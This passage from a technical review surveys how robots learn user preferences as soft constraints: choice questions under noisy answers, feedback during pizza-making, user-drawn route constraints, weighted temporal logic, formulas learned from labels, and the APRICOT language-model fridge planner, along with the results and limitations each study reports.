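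The researchers also tried a target distribution built from the noisy answers, because outside a simulation nobody can observe the answers a user would have given without mistakes. With light noise, this target did clearly worse than the error-free one, scoring 53% instead of 65% when β was 10 in both training and testing. With heavier noise in training, the researchers report that it did better. The advantage was large when the test answers contained few or no errors, but it mostly disappeared when they contained many. For networks trained at β = 1, the noisy target scored 26% and the error-free target 17% when the test answers had no errors. At β = 10 in testing, the scores were 25% and 17%, and both targets scored 13% when the test answers were as noisy as the training answers.

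### From a predicted preference to a plan

Narcomey and colleagues scored the predictions but not the plans a robot would make from them, and predictions that are equally wrong can have very different effects. Suppose a user wants the doors closed, but the robot predicts "no preference". Shutting a door takes time, so the planner leaves the fridge open. If the user doesn't care and the robot predicts "closed", the mistake means only two unnecessary actions in the ten-action kitchen plan. The true positive rate counts each mistake as one failure. The accepted output rate doesn't measure these effects either, because it is based on the ten questions already asked rather than the robot's next task.

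Another experiment suggests that inferring a preference is harder than planning with it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) presents a test in which a robot or software agent has to infer each of 290 preferences from earlier behaviour, including where to put things and in what order to act. The agents failed mostly because they didn't infer the preference, and much less because they couldn't plan with it. They did considerably better when they stated the inferred preference before acting. These agents learned from behaviour rather than choice questions, so the result applies only loosely here, but it supports the decision to concentrate on inference.

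Equal weights could also cause errors that the simulation can't reveal, because every simulated user has them. Suppose a real user has a penalty of 3 for late fruit, 1 for open doors and 1 for each extra door the robot opens. The robot offers two plans:

| | Fruit | Doors at the end | Extra doors opened | This user's cost | Cost with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | early | open | 1 | 2 | 2 |
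| Plan B | late | closed | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The user picks plan A. In the simulation, someone with all three wishes would pick plan B, so the answer counts as evidence against the user's true preference. The robot may conclude that the user doesn't mind open doors. More questions of this kind would strengthen the mistake, because the user is answering carefully and would give the same answer each time.

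Other conditions of the study make the problem easier than it would be in a home. The robot knows the goal, the user's wishes don't change between questions, and only three kinds of wish are possible. Narcomey and colleagues point out that PDDL can express far more. A user who mainly wants the robot to keep away from a sleeping baby would have no way to show this, and the network would still return three values that look certain. The simulated errors also follow the same formula in training and testing. Real users might overlook a feature or judge a plan by its worst moment, but the network was trained only on random errors.

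### Learning from people who are making pizza

Narcomey and colleagues planned to test their method with real users. The nearest published experiment comes from the same laboratory at Yale but uses a different kind of feedback. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 21 people make pizzas with a robot arm. The arm passed containers of ingredients, and the person put the ingredients on the pizza. A small tabletop robot spoke to the participants and sometimes reminded them to give feedback.

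The possible preferences were about the order of the ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and how many containers could be on the shared workspace at once. The robot learned about them when participants pressed one of two buttons to mark its latest action as acceptable or unacceptable. It could also learn from participants' own actions, since someone who adds the cheese before the sauce probably wants the robot to bring the cheese first.

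Candon and colleagues treat both sources as choices, even though the robot asks no questions. They assume that a person who adds cheese preferred this to every other action available at that moment, and that a person who approves of the robot's action preferred it to everything else the robot could have done. The learning program then uses the noisy choice model to find the weights that make these choices most likely.

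They cite the 2024 study for the idea that failing to pursue the goal is worse than breaking a preference, and they keep the two apart. But they then add them together in a single reward:

R = R_goal + γ × R_pref.

Here γ sets how much the preferences matter compared with the goal. The objective is therefore a scalar reward with labelled parts, not a hard goal with soft constraints. Candon and colleagues assume that the preferences never conflict with the goal, which excludes the cases where the difference between these two formulations would matter most.

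In simulation, learning from both the person's actions and their button presses worked better than learning from either alone. After ten pizzas, the average distance between the learned weights and the true ones was 0.15 with both, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with button presses alone. The simulated people pressed a button after every robot action and never pressed the wrong one.

With real people, the researchers measured two things after three pizzas. The first was the same distance between weights. For the second, which they call the conflict percentage, they simulated a robot that follows the learned weights and counted how many of its actions differed from the best ones for the person's true preference.

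| Source of learning | Distance from the true weights | Actions that conflict with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's own actions | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The distances are several times larger than in simulation, partly because the robot had three pizzas to learn from instead of ten. The source's overall effect on the distance was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. The sources also rank differently on the two measures. Using both sources gave the most accurate weights, while using only the person's own actions led to slightly fewer conflicting actions, though the gap is well within the margin of error. More accurate weights don't guarantee better behaviour, so it matters that the 2024 study evaluated only the predictions.

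Participants picked their "true" preference from a prepared set, and the experimenter talked them through some hypothetical situations to make sure they understood it. This let the researchers check the results against a known preference, but it leaves open whether the robot could learn a preference that someone already had in their own kitchen. The researchers ran the learning program on the recorded sessions afterwards, so no participant worked with a robot that had learned from them.

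## Other ways to turn answers into soft constraints

Narcomey and colleagues gave their robot a short list of possible wishes, with equal penalties for violating them, so it had to learn only which wishes a user had. In some other methods, a person writes the constraints and the robot learns how much each one matters. In others, the robot learns the constraint itself, as a logical formula or an English sentence. The designer then has less to foresee, but the robot has to use the user's answers to choose among many more candidates.

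### Constraints that the user draws

A factory manager can easily mark on a map the areas a robot should avoid, but may not realise how much time each one adds to the robot's route. In *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2018) let the user draw these areas, along with one-way roads and speed limits. The robot then shows alternative routes, the user ranks them, and the robot learns a weight for each constraint. In one example, a route that satisfies every constraint takes 62 seconds, and a route that crosses one avoidance area takes 46.

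The weight wᵢ is the smallest time saving for which the user would accept breaking constraint i. If a route P takes time t(P) and has φᵢ(P) road segments that break constraint i, its cost is

C(P) = t(P) + Σ φᵢ(P) × wᵢ.

The robot has the time and the number of violations for every route, so each comparison gives an inequality in the weights. Suppose a direct route crosses one segment in each of two avoidance areas and takes 4 minutes. A longer route crosses only the first area and takes 6 minutes, and a third route avoids both areas and takes 8 minutes.

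- The user prefers the 4-minute route to the 8-minute one, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4.
- The user prefers the 6-minute route to the 4-minute one, so w₂ ≥ 2.

w₁ is therefore at most 2, so the 6-minute route is also at least as good as the 8-minute one. The robot can stop asking, because the best of the three routes is the same whether the weights are, say, 1 and 3 or 0.5 and 2.5.

With more constraints, the robot needs a general test for when to stop asking questions. The weights that fit the answers form a convex region, and so do the weights for which a given route is best. So if the same route is best at every corner of the first region, it is best throughout that region. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers, so the program checks only some of them. Wilde and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the next question. The more successful one finds the smallest weights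 that still fit the answers, which represent the most permissive the user could be. It shows the user the best route for those weights next to the best route so far.

The researchers used the layouts of real industrial facilities but simulated the users. One type of user drew 20 constraints with a range of weights, another drew 10, and a third drew 4 but cared strongly about all of them. The program settled on a route within five to eight rounds for all three. For the user with 20 constraints, the best route was over 80% better than the one that satisfied every constraint. The user with 4 constraints gained little, because the route that satisfied every constraint was usually already the best.

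In a second experiment with random weights, the program took 4 to 12 rounds. Learning improved the final route by 8% to 38% on average, depending on the number of constraints and the range of the weights. The program needed about 20 to 55 seconds to find each new set of weights, which is a long time to wait between questions.

Wilde and colleagues assume that the user never makes a mistake. They therefore don't have to separate the weights from β, but a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights. They suggested a probabilistic model of the user and studies with real people as next steps, and published a user study in 2020.

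People can quickly compare two factory routes, but two plans with 200 steps each are much harder to judge, so a robot could ask about a smaller problem instead. For example, it could learn the penalties for late fruit and open doors while setting a table for one, then use them to plan a dinner party. The penalties carry over only if the user's dislike grows in proportion to the number of violations, and someone who doesn't mind one open door may object strongly to six.

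### Formulas with learned weights

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, also start with conditions that a person has written, but they rank trajectories according to the margin by which each one meets them. An expert writes the task as a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on measured quantities such as distance and speed. Each trajectory has a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

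For conditions joined by "and", the score is the smallest of the individual scores, and for conditions joined by "or", it is the largest. For "always", the score is the smallest over time, and for "eventually", it is the largest. The weighted version multiplies each score by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest. The program learns these weights from the user's choices.

Suppose a robot has to keep a minimum distance from a baby's cot and from a vase. The table shows how many metres each route leaves beyond the minimum, and the resulting scores.

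| Route | Cot margin | Vase margin | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1 (cot) and 2 (vase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

With equal weights, route B is best. If the user picks A over B because A stays further from the cot, a weight of 1 for the cot and 2 for the vase fits that choice. The cot matters more with the lower weight because the smallest weighted value sets the score. Route C goes too close to the vase, so its score is negative whatever the weights are, since multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change the sign.

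The safety guarantee is that no set of answers, however careless, can make an unsafe trajectory score higher than a safe one. The score is a single number, like a scalar reward, but it doesn't need a large weight to keep the requirements ahead of the user's wishes. The guarantee covers only what the formula specifies, so if the expert leaves out the vase, the robot may learn to brush past it.

#### Turning the choices into an integer program

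The program looks for weights that put as many pairs as possible in the order the user chose. To rank A above B, for example, it needs

min(1.0 × w₁, 0.3 × w₂) > min(0.4 × w₁, 0.6 × w₂).

Longer formulas are harder because they nest one operator inside another. If the vase condition is "always stay clear of the vase", each moment has its own weight, and the program has to multiply that weight by the weight on the whole condition. Finding the best weights is difficult when unknown numbers multiply each other. Karagulle and colleagues therefore take logarithms, which turn products into sums:

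log(w × r) = log w + log r.

The program can calculate log r from the trajectory in advance, so log w is the only unknown. Logarithms also preserve order, so the smallest part stays the smallest.

Negative scores have no logarithm, so the program removes the parts of the formula that cannot affect the result. Suppose the robot must visit region A or region B, and it visits only A. A's score is then positive and B's is negative. The larger score counts, so B can't affect the result under any positive weights, and the program deletes it. If the trajectory violates the formula as a whole, the program deletes the positive parts instead. It then uses the absolute values of the negative scores and swaps the minimum and maximum operations.

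These two steps turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, the kind the planner OPTIC solves to choose start times. Variables set to 0 or 1 select which part gives each minimum or maximum, and the solver maximises the number of pairs in the right order. Karagulle and colleagues prove that neither step changes which weights are best.

#### Tests on a simulated robot and on races

In the robot test, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions within 10 seconds, reach a third in the next 10, and stay out of an unsafe square. The researchers made five pairs of trajectories from random weights. They invented three sets of answers, each of which led to a different route: an original set, one with a single answer reversed, and one with all five reversed.

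The researchers count this sensitivity as a strength because the robot picks up small differences in taste. But a careless user could reverse one answer in five, and the robot would change its route just as readily. The researchers gave the answers themselves, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen with real users.

They also applied the method to Formula 1 results, treating the finishing order as the preference. The program learned weights from three races at Monza and predicted the order of the 2025 race there. The table shows the share of driver pairs ordered correctly by the learned weights and by the best of 10,000 random sets of weights.

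| Cars included | Method | Training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random weights | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Finishers only | Integer program | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars | Random weights | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars | Integer program | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The integer program fitted the training races better both times, but predicted the new race better only when the data included cars that didn't finish. With a version of the formula that left out lap times, accuracy for all cars was 90.2% in the training races and 64.7% in the new race. This overfitting could be worse in a home, where a robot might have ten answers and a formula with a separate weight for every moment. The solver also had a four-hour limit, and its solution is guaranteed to be the best only if it finishes within that time.

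### Learning the formula itself

Many users can't write a temporal formula but can watch a robot and judge whether its behaviour is acceptable. *Preference Elicitation and Explanation in Iterative Planning* (Sanneman, 2019) proposes using such judgments to plan a Mars rover's activities, where several teams have competing wishes that change from day to day. The system would show each person sample plans with an activity moved earlier or later, and the person would label each plan "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The system would then learn a formula from the labels, check it with the person, and give it to the planner as a soft constraint. The paper describes proposed doctoral research and reports no results.

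Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, present a working method for learning formulas from labels. The program lists every formula up to a certain size and keeps the ones that fit the user's labels. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the current best guess and a rival formula from the list.
2. Look for a sequence of events that satisfies one formula but not the other.
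3. If there is none, the formulas mean the same thing, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the user whether the sequence is acceptable, and remove every formula that disagrees with the answer.

In their example, a robot should deliver each object before picking up the next. The current guess is that every pickup must eventually be followed by a delivery, and the rival guess also forbids a second pickup in between. The program describes a run in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The user rejects this run, which rules out the current guess. In the kitchen, the robot could find out whether the user means "the apple reaches the table" or "the apple reaches the table before the plate" by showing a run in which the plate arrives before the apple.

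PDDL3's six operators couldn't express the delivery rule, because the rule needs one operator nested inside another. A planner that turns formulas into automata could still use the rule.

#### How many labels it takes

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas with a simulated user who never made mistakes. For 20 of them, the program could ask about any sequence of events. For the other 16, it could ask only about sequences possible in one of four small simulated worlds, such as an office or a taxi network. When the program compared its guess with every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs.

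It needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted sequences and 12.5 in the simulated worlds, both counting an initial sample of ten. Larger formulas needed more labels, from about 11 for the smallest to 21 for the largest, where the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates. That is close to the 22 or 23 answers it would take to narrow 5.1 million candidates to one if each answer removed about half of those remaining.

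Memory and computing time limit the program more than the number of labels does. In one run, raising the size limit by one for the largest formulas produced about 31 million candidates and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. The researchers also set the size limit just above the size of the correct formula, an advantage the program wouldn't have in a home.

Comparing the guess with only the three highest-ranked rivals saved a few questions but often ended the search too early. Across four ways of ranking the rivals, the program returned a wrong formula in 44 of 400 runs with unrestricted sequences and in 135 of 320 runs in the simulated worlds. Testing the final formula on random sequences caught all 44 errors within 60 extra labels, but only 3 of the 135. The wrong formulas in the simulated worlds differed from the right ones only in situations that random behaviour rarely produced.

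In a restricted world, the program can't always find the exact formula, but it doesn't need to. In the taxi network, for example, "reach the destination" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination" allow the same runs, because every delivery requires a pickup. The difference would matter only if the robot moved to a place where it could reach the destination without a passenger.

#### Hints in ordinary language

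Users can also explain what is wrong with a run. The program asks about the type of problem, such as whether something is missing or happens in the wrong order, and then asks for details. If it uses a correct hint to narrow the list of candidate formulas, it needs 10% to 16% fewer labels. But a wrong hint can remove the correct formula. Wrong hints about the type of problem lowered the success rate from 100% to 74% with unrestricted sequences and to 54% in the simulated worlds. Wrong details lowered it to 58% with unrestricted sequences.

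The program can instead use hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. When it did this, wrong hints never kept it from finding the correct formula, although correct hints saved hardly any labels. Since people often describe their wishes imprecisely, this seems the better choice for a household, where a wrong rule could do more harm than a few extra questions.

Roy and Huang leave human users and noisy labels to future work. In their current method, one wrong label would permanently remove the correct formula. Wilde and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

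The designer also can't tell from labels how much a wish matters. A user who marks "plate before apple" as unacceptable might still accept it to save ten minutes. The designer can turn the learned formula into a soft constraint, but has to find the penalty some other way. Sanneman also left open how to weigh one team's wishes against another's. Rahmani and Fu (2025) address part of this problem in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their method learns both the conditions and the user's order of preference among them from comparisons between sequences, but it doesn't measure how many minutes each condition is worth to the user.

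### Preferences written in words

Some wishes are easy to say but awkward to write as formulas, such as "keep the fruit together, whichever shelf it's on". *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to propose such preferences for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The user demonstrates the task twice. A vision-language model describes the fridge before and after each demonstration, and GPT-4 suggests preferences that would explain where the user put everything.

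The system considers five candidate preferences equally likely at the start. It makes a plan for each and asks a language model what share of the items each plan would put in the right place under each preference. If one plan is good enough for all the likely candidates, the robot asks nothing. Otherwise, it uses information gain to choose one of 20 yes-or-no questions that a language model has written to tell the candidates apart. Another language model predicts the answers by playing a user with each of the five preferences.

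The test for "good enough" avoids questions that wouldn't improve the plan. For each candidate, the robot calculates how far a plan falls short of the best available one. It then averages the shortfalls, weighted by how likely each candidate is, and stops asking if the average is at most 0.07. Suppose a plan for six items is perfect under four of the candidates but misplaces two items under the fifth, which has a probability of 0.2. The average shortfall is 0.2 × 2/6, or about 0.067, so the robot doesn't ask. With three misplaced items, the average would be 0.1 and the robot would ask. Wang and colleagues prove that, with these settings, the final plan scores at most 35 percentage points below the best one, plus any errors in the candidate list and the planner.

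#### Making the groceries fit

A preference may be impossible to satisfy in a crowded fridge. To handle this, the planner first uses a language model to give each item a rough location, such as the left side of the bottom shelf. A search program then tries exact positions within that area and checks each for collisions, using a 3D scan of the fridge and boxes around the objects. It keeps the ten best partial arrangements as it adds each item. If something doesn't fit, the planner tells the language model which item caused the problem, and the model revises the plan, up to four times.

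In one test, the first plan put a pineapple and a red pepper on the left side of the bottom shelf, which had room for only one. After the collision check, the language model moved the pepper to the right side of the top shelf, which also satisfied the user's preference.

Physical limits are hard constraints in this design, and the preference determines which feasible plan is best. But the planner can fail to find a feasible plan even if one exists, because the language model may not suggest the right locations in its few attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner isn't guaranteed to meet the hard constraints, and suggest using the language model to guide a complete search instead.

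#### Results and failures

The researchers tested the questions on 100 artificial cases, using a language model to simulate the user. They counted an inferred preference as correct if the plan it led to was also the best plan for the true preference.

| Method | Correct preferences |
|---|---|
| Summarise the demonstrations without asking | 35% |
| Let one language model run the whole conversation | 39% |
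| Let a language model question the user about listed candidates | 43% |
| APRICOT | 58% |

APRICOT asked 2.15 questions on average, 72% and 46% fewer than the other two methods that asked questions. The user wouldn't wait long between questions, because the system does the slow work beforehand, but the researchers timed that work at nearly ten minutes.

Of the 42 failures, 11 happened because the true preference wasn't among the five candidates, 9 because the simulated user answered wrongly, and 6 because the system predicted answers wrongly when choosing or interpreting a question. Another 8 came from disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. For the more complicated preferences, asking more questions made the results worse, because each question was another chance for the language models to make a mistake.

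These figures are hard to apply to real users. People might answer more reliably than the simulated user, but their wishes might be harder to guess. The study used GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and newer models are better, so the error rates may be lower today. Better models wouldn't necessarily make yes-or-no questions the right format, though. In the ReSHAPE tests on trip planning, showing single plans worked better than asking in words.

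Wang and colleagues also ran nine scenarios with a real mobile robot. In the hardest group, it found collision-free places for 96% of the objects, and 89% were in places that matched the inferred preference. But the inferred preference itself was correct in six of nine cases according to the individual results, or five according to the reported average of 56%. In two of the scenarios with a wrong preference, the robot had asked no questions. The researchers generated all the preferences at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the robot could learn what a real household wants.

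### Learning from demonstrations alone

A robot can also try to learn soft constraints without asking questions. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues propose a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Their method learns both hard and soft constraints, and they give the example of a driver who must decide whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. The constraints can apply to states, actions or features of states, so a robot can reuse them in a new setting that shares some of these.

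Demonstrations don't require the user to judge unfamiliar plans, but they show only what the user did in one situation. If someone sets the table without opening the drawer, they may want it left shut or not need anything from it. A choice question removes this doubt by offering two plans that differ only in whether the robot opens the drawer.

Telling a strong wish from an absolute rule is just as difficult with demonstrations as with choices. A driver who always obeys the speed limit may treat it as absolute, or may never have had a good reason to break it. Seeing the driver speed to a hospital would suggest that the limit is soft, but most people rarely give such a demonstration. APRICOT uses demonstrations to suggest possible preferences and questions to choose between them.

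### What each method can express

| What the robot learns | What someone fixes beforehand | What it can express | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which wishes the user has, as in the kitchen study | Three kinds of wish and their penalties | Any combination of the listed wishes | How much each wish matters to this user |
| Weights for constraints drawn on a map | The constraints | How much time each constraint is worth | The order of events, or a wish that the user didn't draw |
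| Weights within a formula | The formula | How comfortably a trajectory meets each condition | Breaking a required condition in exchange for something else |
| The formula | The basic facts and a size limit | Complicated rules about order and repetition | How much a rule matters |
| A sentence | Two demonstrations and the language model's suggestions | Categories, exceptions and conditional wishes | A reliable trade-off between wishes |

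The way APRICOT scores its plans limits how well sentences work as soft constraints. A sentence could express that keeping the milk cold matters more than keeping the fruit together, but the score is the share of items in the right place, so a misplaced bottle of milk counts the same as a misplaced apple.

A user might say, "Keep the drawer shut while the baby is asleep, unless opening it saves more than five minutes." Roy and Huang's program could learn the first half of this rule if the list of facts includes whether the baby is asleep. Wilde and colleagues' method could learn the five-minute threshold, but only after someone had written the rest of the rule. In Karagulle and colleagues' method, a formula that required the drawer to be shut would rule out opening it, however much time that saved.

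A robot could combine two of these methods by learning the rule from labels and then the penalty for breaking it from comparisons. Judging by the simulations, this might take about 16 labels and five to eight comparisons, which is roughly as many answers as a patient user might give. Both figures assume the user never makes a mistake, so a robot that allowed for errors would need to ask more questions.
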